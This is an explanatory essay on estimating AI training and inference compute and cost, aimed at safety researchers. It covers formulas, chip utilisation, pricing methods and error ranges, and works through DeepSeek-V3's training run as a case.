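# Compute accounting and AI cost estimation as a skill for safety researchers

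## Training compute, inference compute and cost: the basic quantities

Compute accounting means estimating how much computation an AI system took to train, how much it takes to run, and what that computation costs. Some developers publish these figures, or enough detail for an outsider to derive them. When they don't, analysts work from whatever they can find, such as a guess at the model's size, the number of chips in a data centre, or a press report on how long a training run lasted. Most estimates are the product of only three or four numbers, but it is hard to know which numbers to include and how wrong each could be.

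The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that predict text. Each has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets their values by running the model over a very large body of text and correcting its predictions. Inference is using the finished model to produce output. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, units that are often a short word or part of a longer one.

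### Amounts and speeds

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a number of FLOP is an amount of work. FLOP/s, or operations per second, is the speed of a chip or cluster. Lennart Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, compared the amount of work to the distance of a journey, which takes more or less time depending on the vehicle. Many papers write "FLOPs", which can mean either the amount or the speed depending on context. The petaflop/s-day, common in older papers, is an amount of work, although its name sounds like a speed. It equals 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

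Counting operations inconsistently can also throw an estimate off by a factor of two. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction. Some authors count that instruction as one operation, but chip makers count it as two when they state peak speeds. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI compute, also counts two in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*.

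### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

When a model processes a token, nearly all the computation is matrix multiplication. The chip multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. This computation is called the forward pass, and inference consists only of forward passes.

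Training adds a backward pass. The training program scores the model's prediction against the actual next token (the score is the loss, and lower is better) and works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Every layer of the network requires two calculations for this. One gives the effect of the layer's parameters on the loss, which the program needs in order to adjust them. The other gives the effect of the layer's inputs, which it needs in order to carry on to the layer before. Each calculation is a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, as the derivation in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, shows. The backward pass therefore costs about 4N, and the two passes together about 6N. For a run over D tokens:

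training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. Generating a 1,000-token answer with it takes 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, so the training run uses as much compute as about three billion such answers.

In a dense model every token passes through every parameter, so N is the size of the model. Many current models are instead mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many parallel blocks, the experts, and a small routing component that sends each token to a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are its active parameters, and only these count toward N. For example, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam has 256 experts in each such layer and uses eight per token, so 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters are active. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6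 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give 7.2 × 10²⁵, which is 21 times too high. The total still determines how much memory the model needs, because the chips have to hold all the experts.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. For a model of typical proportions, How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of attention compute to all other compute as the text length in tokens divided by eight times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network). With a width of about 8,000, attention takes as much compute as everything else at around 64,000 tokens. It makes little difference at the shorter lengths usual in the main stage of training. Reflection AI left it out and estimated the omission at about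 2%.

An estimate that stops at 6ND can miss a large part of the compute used to make a modern model. The figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from bulk text. Reflection then trained Beam with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and successful attempts are reinforced. Pretraining used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days. The main reinforcement learning campaign used about 10,500 chips for roughly four weeks, or about twice as many chip-days. For every chip that updated the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 others generated attempts, so most of the hardware in this stage of training was running inference.

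### From chips and days to FLOP

The other route starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its model database, estimates the training compute of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model from OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed that training took about 2,500 days of V100 time. A V100 has a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch assumed a utilisation of 30%. Multiplying these four numbers gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

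Chips run faster on numbers with fewer digits, so data sheets list a separate peak speed for each number format. Epoch gives the example of MedBERT, a small medical model whose developers did not report the format, which leaves a fourfold uncertainty in estimates of its training compute.

No training run reaches its chips' peak speed. Memory often supplies data more slowly than the arithmetic units can use it, and chips in a cluster wait for one another's results to cross the network. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, at 30–50% for large runs. Because this figure is often a guess, Epoch prefers to estimate compute by counting operations when it knows the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

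Mixture-of-experts models tend to have lower utilization. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on a widely used training library, explains that extra experts need extra chips to hold them but don't add matching work per token, so communication takes up more of each step. Beam's pretraining ran at 21% of peak speed in steady operation, and at 18% once Reflection included the slow warm-up after each restart. The run also had to recover from interruptions 103 times, and other work occupied the cluster for 1.7 days. Only 77% of the calendar time went into progress that survived into the finished model. The 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used in pretraining was about 13% of what the 6,144 chips could have done at peak speed in 21.9 days. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates and assumed 40% utilization would have overestimated the run's compute threefold.

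### Scaling laws and the size of models

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's loss to the parameters, data and compute used to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls as a power law in each of the three, as long as the other two are not in short supply. Doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. Developers use this regularity to forecast the results of large training runs from smaller ones. Before training Beam, Reflection fitted a curve to models with roughly 0.3 to 6 billion active parameters, and the full model matched the curve's prediction.

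Since compute is roughly 6ND, a fixed budget can buy a large model trained on little data or a small one trained on a lot. The compute-optimal choice is the split that gives the lowest loss. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large each correction should be), which the earlier team had not matched to the length of each run. To test their result, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280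 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad exam-style benchmark, and Gopher scored 60%.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. Substituting D = 20N into the training formula, 6ND, gives 120N², so a compute budget alone implies a model size. The rule no longer describes current practice, because it minimises loss for a given amount of training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model. If users put T tokens through the finished model, lifetime compute is 6ND + 2NT, and inference uses more compute than training once T exceeds 3D. A smaller N lowers both terms, while extra training data adds compute only once. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) includes inference in the calculation, which shifts the optimum towards smaller models trained for longer. In its experiments, quality kept improving far beyond 20 tokens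 per parameter.

Developers have gone the same way. Epoch AI counts 214 training tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3-70B and 484 per active parameter for the Chinese model Kimi K2. Beam's figure is about 1,000. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that this ratio has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022 among models whose parameters anyone can download. Here too, the ratio depends on which parameters are counted. Kimi K2 has only 15.5 tokens per total parameter, which would make a heavily trained model look undertrained.

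### Three prices for one run

There are at least three ways to convert a FLOP count into a dollar cost, and *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compares them. Cloud rental cost is chip-hours times an hourly rate. Amortised cost is the value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. Capital cost is the price of the whole cluster.

An invented run shows how much they differ. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40% utilisation deliver that in 4.17 million chip-hours, or about five weeks on 5,000 chips. In this example, each chip costs $40,000 new, including its share of servers and networking, rents for $3 an hour, and draws one kilowatt at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses value as fast as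 newer chips improve on it, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. For a short run on new chips, this is a loss of about 32% of the purchase price per year of use.

| Price | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware plus energy | 4.17 million chip-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year × $40,000 × 32%, plus $0.3 million for electricity | $6.5 million |
| Cloud rental | 4.17 million chip-hours × $3 | $12.5 million |
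| Capital cost of the cluster | 5,000 chips × $40,000 | $200 million |

All three figures are correct, and the largest is about 30 times the smallest, which is a realistic spread. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on rental prices are on average about twice the amortised cost, and that buying the hardware costs 10 to 100 times the amortised cost. For OpenAI's GPT-4, they estimated an amortised cost of $40 million and a cost of $800 million to acquire the cluster.

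Which price to use depends on the question. The capital cost measures the barrier to entry, since a company that wants to train such a model on its own machines must first find the $200 million. The rental price is what a university group without a cluster would pay. The amortised price suits a developer that owns its chips and keeps them busy, because it charges five weeks of depreciation to the run and the rest to other projects. It also depends on how fast hardware improves. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the recent improvement in chip performance per dollar at 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, the hardware part of the amortised price rises by about a fifth.

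None of the three includes the experiments and failed attempts that precede a final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, which would raise the invented example from $6.5 million to between $8 million and $26 million. Salaries are extra, and for the four models they studied closely, research staff accounted for 29–49% of the total cost, including equity.

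### Error ranges, and when a factor of two matters

Because these estimates are products, their errors multiply. Suppose an analyst's best guess for a run is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the number of chips could be off by a factor of two either way, and so could the duration. The true figure could then be anywhere from a quarter of the estimate (2 × 10²⁴) to four times it (3.2 × 10²⁵). The arithmetic midpoint of that range is more than twice the best guess, but on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the best guess is in the middle. Analysts therefore state uncertainty as a factor or in orders of magnitude. Epoch AI sorts the entries in its database by whether they should be accurate to within a factor of 3 ("confident"), 10 ("likely") or 31 ("speculative"), each meant as a 90% interval. A hardware estimate that lacks only the utilisation still counts as confident. Epoch's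 figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it depends on secondhand reports.

An uncertainty of a factor of 31 is useless for budgeting, but it can be enough for placing a model in history because compute and cost grow so fast. Epoch AI reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a factor-of-two error in compute equals about five months of growth. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, so the same error in cost equals about seven months. Under the 2020 scaling law, doubling the compute also lowers a model's loss by only about 3%.

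A factor-of-two error can be decisive when an estimate is close to a fixed threshold. An estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP that may be off by a factor of two in either direction does not settle whether a run crossed 10²⁵. A factor of two also matters to whoever pays for the compute, because a technique that doubles the compute needed for each answer halves the number of answers a given set of chips can produce. In comparisons, though, shared errors cancel. If two methods run on the same chips at the same utilisation, a wrong guess about that utilisation changes both cost estimates by the same factor, so their ratio can be accurate even when neither total is.

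## Why safety researchers are urged to learn compute estimation

Most people who recommend learning compute estimation are thinking of forecasters, who try to predict how fast AI will progress, and governance specialists, who work on how governments and companies should control it. Writers seldom make the case to technical safety researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to notice when they don't. Several of the arguments also apply to technical research, some more strongly than others.

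### Who recommends the skill, and to whom

*Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview with an early advocate of measuring compute, recorded for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Hernandez worked on Foresight, an OpenAI safety team that studied trends in machine learning. With Dario Amodei, he had shown that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018. He wanted to give politicians and researchers shared evidence for deciding how much attention AI deserved, because "otherwise it seems like people can talk past each other". He said the team's work "should inform research agendas" as well as policy. But when Koehler asked about careers in AI hardware, Hernandez talked about policy and forecasting, and called the policy path "pretty speculative". For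 forecasting chip progress, he most wanted people who had built chips.

Lennart Heim's 2021 series *Transformative AI and Compute* is also mainly for forecasters and governance specialists. Heim argued that compute is easier to measure than data quality or algorithmic innovation, which makes it useful for predicting and regulating progress. He doubted that it could help make a system safe, because a developer can only use more or less of it, whereas algorithms could be designed to follow human intentions and data could be made less biased. One reader commented that they were "upskilling in compute governance", which means governing AI by controlling chips and computing power.

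The most explicit career recommendation is 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware*, which suggests that people with hardware expertise use it to reduce risks from AI. Nearly all the work it lists is forecasting or governance, such as estimating how fast chips become more cost-effective, mapping the supply chain and designing schemes to monitor large training runs. Its author estimated that, as of mid-2023, roughly 3 to 12 full-time equivalents were forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware out of concern about existential risk, and 10 to 20 were working on other compute governance projects. The review warns that becoming an expert "will not be a good fit for most people", and expects the returns to extra hardware expertise to diminish faster in governance work that isn't mainly about hardware. The expertise it describes takes years to acquire and goes far beyond what someone needs to estimate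 a training run's compute from a parameter count or a chip's data sheet.

In its opinion piece *Please Report Your Compute*, written soon after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, Epoch AI asked machine-learning researchers in general to state the FLOP used in training whenever they publish a model. None of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three major AI conferences in 2021 had done so unambiguously. Epoch AI also encouraged readers to learn the estimation methods. Most of its reasons concern scientific practice and regulation, but one involves safety researchers. If analysts can predict from compute trends when new capabilities will appear, they can warn safety and ethics researchers early to help them set priorities. Safety researchers would use these forecasts but wouldn't have to make them themselves.

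Explicit advice for technical safety researchers to learn compute estimation remains scarce in 2025 and 2026. In early 2025, QURI, a research institute that works on quantifying uncertainty, ran the *$300 Fermi Model Competition* to encourage Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built from a few known or guessable quantities. It accepted estimates on any subject. *Report on Frontier Model Training* comes closer to addressing researchers, with the stated hope that it "helps people prioritize their research agendas". It breaks down the cost of a large training run and finds that chips probably made up a slim majority and that power was not a major expense.

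### What a researcher could use the numbers for

Much of the case for measuring compute is that the other sources of AI progress are hard to measure. Hernandez divided AI progress into compute, algorithms and data. He said that without knowing how much compute went into a new model, it is hard to tell whether the model is better because of its design or mostly because it is bigger. Once he had measured compute, the remaining uncertainty was in algorithms and data, so he and Tom Brown studied algorithms next. They worked out how much compute later designs needed to match the performance of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Heim gives their result as a 44-fold improvement.

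Their method measures algorithmic progress in units of compute, and so do most later ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given level of capability, through better algorithms or data. Estimates vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold improvement a year for language models. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a far higher figure for catch-up progress, the reduction in compute needed to match what earlier models could already do. The discussion under that post raises the problem that the estimate leaves out proprietary models, because analysts lack good compute figures for them. So the claim that compute is easy to measure holds mainly for the developer that runs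 the chips.

Researchers can also use compute figures to work out who could build a given model. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At equal utilisation, a training run that took Colossus 2 thirty days would take the Horinger site about 14 months. A safety researcher might use such comparisons to judge how many developers would have to adopt a technique before it covered the most capable models. This one covers only two sites, though, and a company or country may have many others.

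The argument closest to technical work is that a safety method has to be affordable at the scale companies run their models. Suppose a developer wants a second model to read everything its main model writes and flag anything suspicious. Reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one, so a monitor as large as the main model adds about 100% to the compute used to write the text, and a monitor one-tenth the size adds about 10%. The large monitor could instead check a random 5% of outputs, which would add 5%, but it would miss anything suspicious in the rest. A researcher who does this calculation at the start of a project can choose which design to test. Neither the 80,000 Hours review nor *Please Report Your Compute* makes this argument.

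Some familiarity with the quantities also helps a reader interpret claims about cost. Developing a model costs more than its final training run, so a developer's figure for that run can be mistaken for the cost of the whole project. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* compared the cost of final runs with spending on R&D compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and disclosed that spending. Epoch expected companies that can learn from the leaders to need fewer experiments and so to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fitted this pattern and Z.ai didn't, and Epoch called the evidence inconclusive. A reader who knows the difference between the two kinds of spending will ask which one a low figure refers to, without needing to make a new estimate.

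Perhaps the most ambitious claim is that the skill helps researchers choose problems that larger models won't solve or make irrelevant. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs will use about 125 times as much compute at the end of a three-year project as at its start. A researcher studying a failure such as the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes could measure it in models whose training compute spans a factor of 100. If the failure shrinks steadily across that range, scaling may remove it before the project ends, but if it grows, the project becomes more valuable. The same reasoning favours safety methods that improve as compute grows.

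The compute estimate supplies only the horizontal axis of that graph. Someone still has to measure the failure, and the trend may not continue beyond the models tested. A similar gap came up in the interview with Hernandez, who said that anyone in the 1960s who knew Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) would last was ready to predict the internet and smartphones. Koehler replied that the trend predicted cheaper computation, which seemed to be only part of what that prediction required. Compute trends also leave out how a particular failure changes as models grow, which is often what matters most for safety research.

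### What courses teach

Training programmes for AI safety tend to treat compute as background knowledge. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit whose free courses have trained 12,000 people, offers a 30-hour course, *Technical AI Safety*, for those who want technical grounding. The course outline covers safer training, tests for dangerous behaviour, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and defences against misuse, but has no unit on compute or cost.

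BlueDot Impact covers the subject in *AGI Strategy*, a more general 25-hour course that it recommends taking first. The course is partly for people heading into technical safety roles who want "the strategic picture first". An earlier outline set aside 30 minutes for the technical trends behind AI progress, and the revised unit opens with the question of what drives progress. For its AI Safety Fundamentals programme, BlueDot also recorded an article on compute trends in which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues explain how to calculate training compute. Listeners may learn how the calculation works, but they aren't required to do one themselves.

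MIT's student group MAIA runs an eight-week reading group, also called AI Safety Fundamentals. One week's syllabus, MAIA's *Transformative AI and Current Trajectory*, covers evidence on compute, data, algorithmic efficiency and the use of extra compute at inference. Its learning objectives include describing current trends and the arguments for acceleration or slowdown, but no calculation. The scaling-law papers by Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. are optional reading. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) includes compute governance in a later week. The group assigns no work outside its meetings, which leaves little time for practice.

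ARENA, a London bootcamp that trains engineers for alignment research, once spent four days on a related subject. *ARENA 2.0* (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023) describes the chapter, Training at Scale, which introduced chips, parallel computing and training across many machines. Participants gave its structure a median score of 5 out of 10, against 9 for the chapter on transformers and interpretability. Those most eager to learn the material would have preferred to build more of it from first principles, because the ready-made software libraries hid details they needed to understand. The organisers decided to drop the chapter and move its most important parts elsewhere. ARENA's 2026 schedule lists neural networks, transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, evaluations of language models, and final projects, with no block on compute or cost.

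University courses for people who build models have students practice the arithmetic. In spring 2026 Stanford taught CS336, in which students write and train a language model with very little starter code. The second lecture covered resource accounting, meaning how much computation and memory each part of training requires. Later, students fitted a scaling law to the results of small training runs, and a separate lecture covered inference. A student's notes on the second lecture, *Resource Accounting for Transformer Models*, start with a practice question about how long it would take to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

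The training formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's data sheet lists a speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, but the chip reaches it only on matrices in which half the entries are zero in a fixed pattern, so the student has to halve it for ordinary training. At 40% utilisation, 1,024 chips deliver about 4.05 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the run takes 180 days. The multiplication is easy, so the likely mistake is choosing the wrong inputs. Using the listed speed, for example, would give 90 days.

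### Objections

Specialists already publish these estimates, and anyone can use them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* links to a public database of over 3,700 models, which the institute updated on 24 November 2026. A few dozen experts can keep such figures current for the whole field, and will usually do it better than an interpretability researcher who tries it once a year. The 80,000 Hours review supports this division of labour, saying that hardware expertise is less useful outside hardware-focused work.

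This is a good reason for most researchers not to produce their own estimates of frontier models, but they still have to pick the right published figure. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A researcher who wants to know how much agent activity there will be to monitor needs the first number, and would underestimate the growth by using the second. Researchers also won't find the cost of a monitor they have just designed in a database. Hernandez argued more broadly that people who can't explain an expert's argument may later regret a decision based on it. Technical researchers therefore benefit from learning enough to read an estimate critically and adapt it to their own project.

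AI tools weaken the case for practising the arithmetic. A language model can look up a chip's speed, apply the formula and produce a range within seconds. QURI observed in early 2025 that such models had already made Fermi estimates much easier, but that few people were taking advantage of them. Having a tool evidently doesn't give people the habit of asking for a number. They also need to know enough to notice when an answer used total parameters instead of active ones, or the wrong peak speed. The CS336 instructors forbid students to have a language model solve assignments directly. They also advise students to turn off AI autocomplete, which they have found makes it "much harder to engage deeply with the content". Their experience comes from a programming course and may not carry over to a few lines of multiplication. A researcher can reasonably leave the calculation to a tool and spend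 the time on the assumptions.

False precision is a more serious worry. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) warns that true costs could be several times larger or smaller than its estimates, which are built on other estimates. Someone who quotes a single dollar figure can easily leave that warning out. Defenders can answer that learning the method includes learning how errors combine. If three inputs are multiplied and each is uncertain by a factor of two, the product could be off by a factor of eight at worst. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, some will cancel, and the equivalent range for the product is a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. *Introduction to Fermi estimates* (2022) argues that because errors can cancel in this way, breaking a quantity into parts sometimes gives a better answer than guessing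 it directly. But two inputs taken from the same press leak may well be wrong in the same direction, in which case their errors aren't independent and the narrower range is also falsely precise.

The last objection is that newcomers have better uses for their time. McDougall and O'Rourke call hands-on engineering experience "a massive bottleneck for starting a career in AI safety", and a researcher who can't run an experiment gains little from knowing what it would cost at scale. This is a strong argument against spending years on hardware training, but a much weaker one against learning the basics. Stanford's resource-accounting lecture lasts 80 minutes, while the 2023 ARENA programme aimed to give each participant at least 240 hours of study. The lecture requires some knowledge of machine learning and calculus, but technical safety researchers need most of that anyway.

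### Whether practice improves judgment

No published study appears to have tested whether learning compute estimation leads safety researchers to make better decisions. The argument that it does is mostly about feedback. *Introduction to Fermi estimates* recommends such exercises as a way to practise building models of the world, since people can often look up the answer afterwards. With compute, they can do this only when a developer has published enough to check against, and otherwise they may never discover their errors. Someone who estimated the training compute of Reflection AI's Beam from its chips and dates could compare the result with the published record and find that it was off by a factor of three.

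Estimates can be accurate when the people making them have good data. *CS336 2026 Lecture 2* (2026), a set of notes on the Stanford course, reports that a training run of 10²³ FLOP by Marin, an open model-building project, matched the forecast made beforehand. This is evidence that the method works for a team that controls its own run, but it doesn't show that a course in the method changes which research problems people choose.

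The closest research is on calibration training, in which people practise attaching probabilities to their answers until, say, the things they call 70% likely turn out true about 70% of the time. Hernandez had used it at the streaming company Twitch, where he thought it made colleagues more willing to talk in probabilities. He pointed out that almost all the studies used trivia questions, so nobody knew how well the skill transferred to other subjects. ARENA's organisers had a similar difficulty with their own course, because they had relied largely on participants' reports of what they had learned. Hernandez suggested training people on about ten topics, in different orders, to see whether those who became well calibrated on some were also well calibrated on topics they had not yet practised.

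## DeepSeek-V3: counting a training run two ways and pricing it

In December 2024 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that anyone can download. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million. A month later, investors and commentators took the figure as evidence that frontier AI had become cheap. DeepSeek published enough detail for an outsider to estimate the run's compute in two ways, from the model and from the hardware, then check the price and work out roughly what else the company had to pay for.

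### Counting operations

V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The training formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Anyone can check the first input, because the weights are public and DeepSeek lists the model's dimensions. V3 has 61 layers and represents each token with 7,168 numbers. In 58 of the layers, each token passes through nine experts, one that every token uses and eight selected from 256. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters, so nine experts per layer across the 58 layers total 23.0 billion. The attention matrices add about 11.4 billion. The first three layers, which have no experts, and the tables that convert between tokens and numbers account for the rest.

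The number of tokens is harder to check, because outsiders can't recover the amount of training text from the finished model. Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, noted this in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek's figures are at least consistent, since the stages in its training schedule (10 trillion, 4.3 trillion and 0.5 trillion tokens) add up to the reported 14.8 trillion.

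The formula also leaves out some of the work. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a later paper on V3's hardware, puts the training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token for texts of 4,096 tokens. Six times the active parameters is 222 billion, and most of the difference is attention. The higher figure raises the total by 13%, to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, the paper's figure is less than 1% above the formula's. Attention makes up a larger share of the work in V3 because the model uses so few of its parameters for each token.

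The omission matters much more in the next stage, when DeepSeek extended the length of text that V3 can handle, first to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. The published batch sizes and step counts imply about 126 billion tokens of training. This stage needed less than 1% as much compute as pretraining by the formula, but it took 4.5% as many chip-hours. Each token took about five times as much chip time as in pretraining, probably because of attention.

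### Counting chip time

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same speed at the arithmetic used here. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours (9.59 × 10⁹ chip-seconds), or about 54 days on the whole cluster. Dividing the operation count by the chip-seconds gives an average of 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

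The utilisation depends on which peak speed the analyst uses. An H800 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training in 2024, and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. V3's average training speed was 35% of the 16-bit peak and 17% of the 8-bit peak.

Both figures are valid because the run used both formats. DeepSeek did most of the large matrix multiplications in 8-bit and kept sensitive parts, including attention and the choice of experts, in more precise formats. The 35% is useful for comparing V3 with earlier 16-bit runs, and it falls within their normal range. The 17% is the share of the chips' faster 8-bit peak that the run used, so most of the available speed went unused. Much of the loss came from communication between chips, which would have taken about as long as the arithmetic if the two hadn't overlapped. Overlapping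 them required reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. DeepSeek's engineers also had to move partial sums out of the fast 8-bit circuits at regular intervals, because those circuits didn't add precisely enough.

An analyst who knew only the chip-hours could easily overestimate V3's training compute. At 40% utilisation, the middle of Epoch AI's typical range, the 16-bit peak gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 16% above the operation count. If the analyst then learns that V3 trained in 8-bit and switches to the 8-bit peak without changing the 40%, the estimate rises to 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.3 times the operation count. The estimate gets worse because the 40% comes from experience with 16-bit training. Nvidia also advertises an even higher 8-bit speed for matrices in which half the entries are zero, and using that would give an estimate 4.6 times the operation count.

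The two counts are less independent than they look. DeepSeek reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and 14.8 times 180,000 is exactly 2,664,000. The company probably calculated the total from that rate, so a mistake in the number of tokens would affect both counts equally. Comparing the counts can reveal a large error in the chip-hours, since a speed above the chip's peak would be impossible, but not an error of a factor of two. If the run had taken twice as many hours, utilisation would have been 17% of the 16-bit peak, which is poor but possible.

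### The price and what it leaves out

DeepSeek priced the run by assuming an H800 rents for $2 an hour. At that rate, pretraining cost $5.328 million, the extension to longer texts cost $238,000, and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and answer well, cost $10,000.

DeepSeek used its own cluster for the run, so this figure is what the chip time would have cost to rent. The price is fair, because depreciation and electricity for the same chip-hours come to $4.3 million under the assumptions of the invented run in the first section, somewhat less than DeepSeek's figure.

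DeepSeek also said the figure covers only the official training run and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment changes or removes one component to measure its effect.) Multiplying chip-hours by a rental rate also leaves out salaries, the cost of collecting and cleaning the training text, and the cost of other models that V3 depended on. DeepSeek had tested much of the design on an earlier model, V2, and used outputs from an R1-series model to teach V3 to reason during post-training.

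The technical report describes one of the excluded experiments in enough detail to estimate its cost. Before committing to 8-bit training, DeepSeek tried it on two smaller models, the larger about the size of V2, and compared the results with 16-bit training. Each run covered about a trillion tokens. V2 has 21 billion active parameters, so each run of the larger model took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the 8-bit and 16-bit runs together used about 8% of V3's pretraining compute. At V3's cost per operation, that is roughly $400,000 to test one engineering choice, though the 16-bit run would have been slower and more expensive than this rate implies. A dozen experiments on this scale would have cost nearly as much as the final run.

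The best available guide to the compute used by the whole programme of experiments is the range Cottier and colleagues found, 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. Their staff share of 29–49% comes from four models built by large Western companies, so it may not fit DeepSeek. Amodei put the cost of 50,000 chips of the same generation at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. The invented run assumed $40,000 per chip, including servers and networking.

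| What the figure covers | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, as DeepSeek reported it | 2.788 million chip-hours × $2 | $5.6 million |
| Final run and experiments | $5.6 million × 1.2 to 4 | $7–22 million |
| Final run, experiments and staff | previous row ÷ 0.71 to 0.51 | $9–44 million |
| Buying the 2,048-chip cluster | 2,048 × $20,000 to $40,000 | $41–82 million |
| Buying the 50,000 chips that DeepSeek reportedly had | 50,000 × $20,000 | about $1 billion |

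Adding the rows would count the chips twice, because the rental price already includes a charge for using them. The third row is the closest to V3's development cost, but it is uncertain by a factor of five.

The last row depends on a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Amodei cited with the warning that it might not be true. According to that report, DeepSeek had a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s, the last of which are less efficient for training. The essay corrects Amodei's earlier description of them in interviews as 50,000 H100s. If the total of 50,000 is right, V3's final run took 0.6% of the chip-hours that DeepSeek's fleet could supply in a year, leaving the rest available for experiments, other models and serving users.

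### How people read the figure in January 2025

V3's price attracted little attention outside the industry until January, when DeepSeek released R1, a model based on V3 that works through problems step by step before it answers. CTV News later reported that investors around the world then sold technology stocks, fearing that DeepSeek's cheaper systems threatened the dominance of companies such as Nvidia. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described the mood in the industry and the markets as "hysteria".

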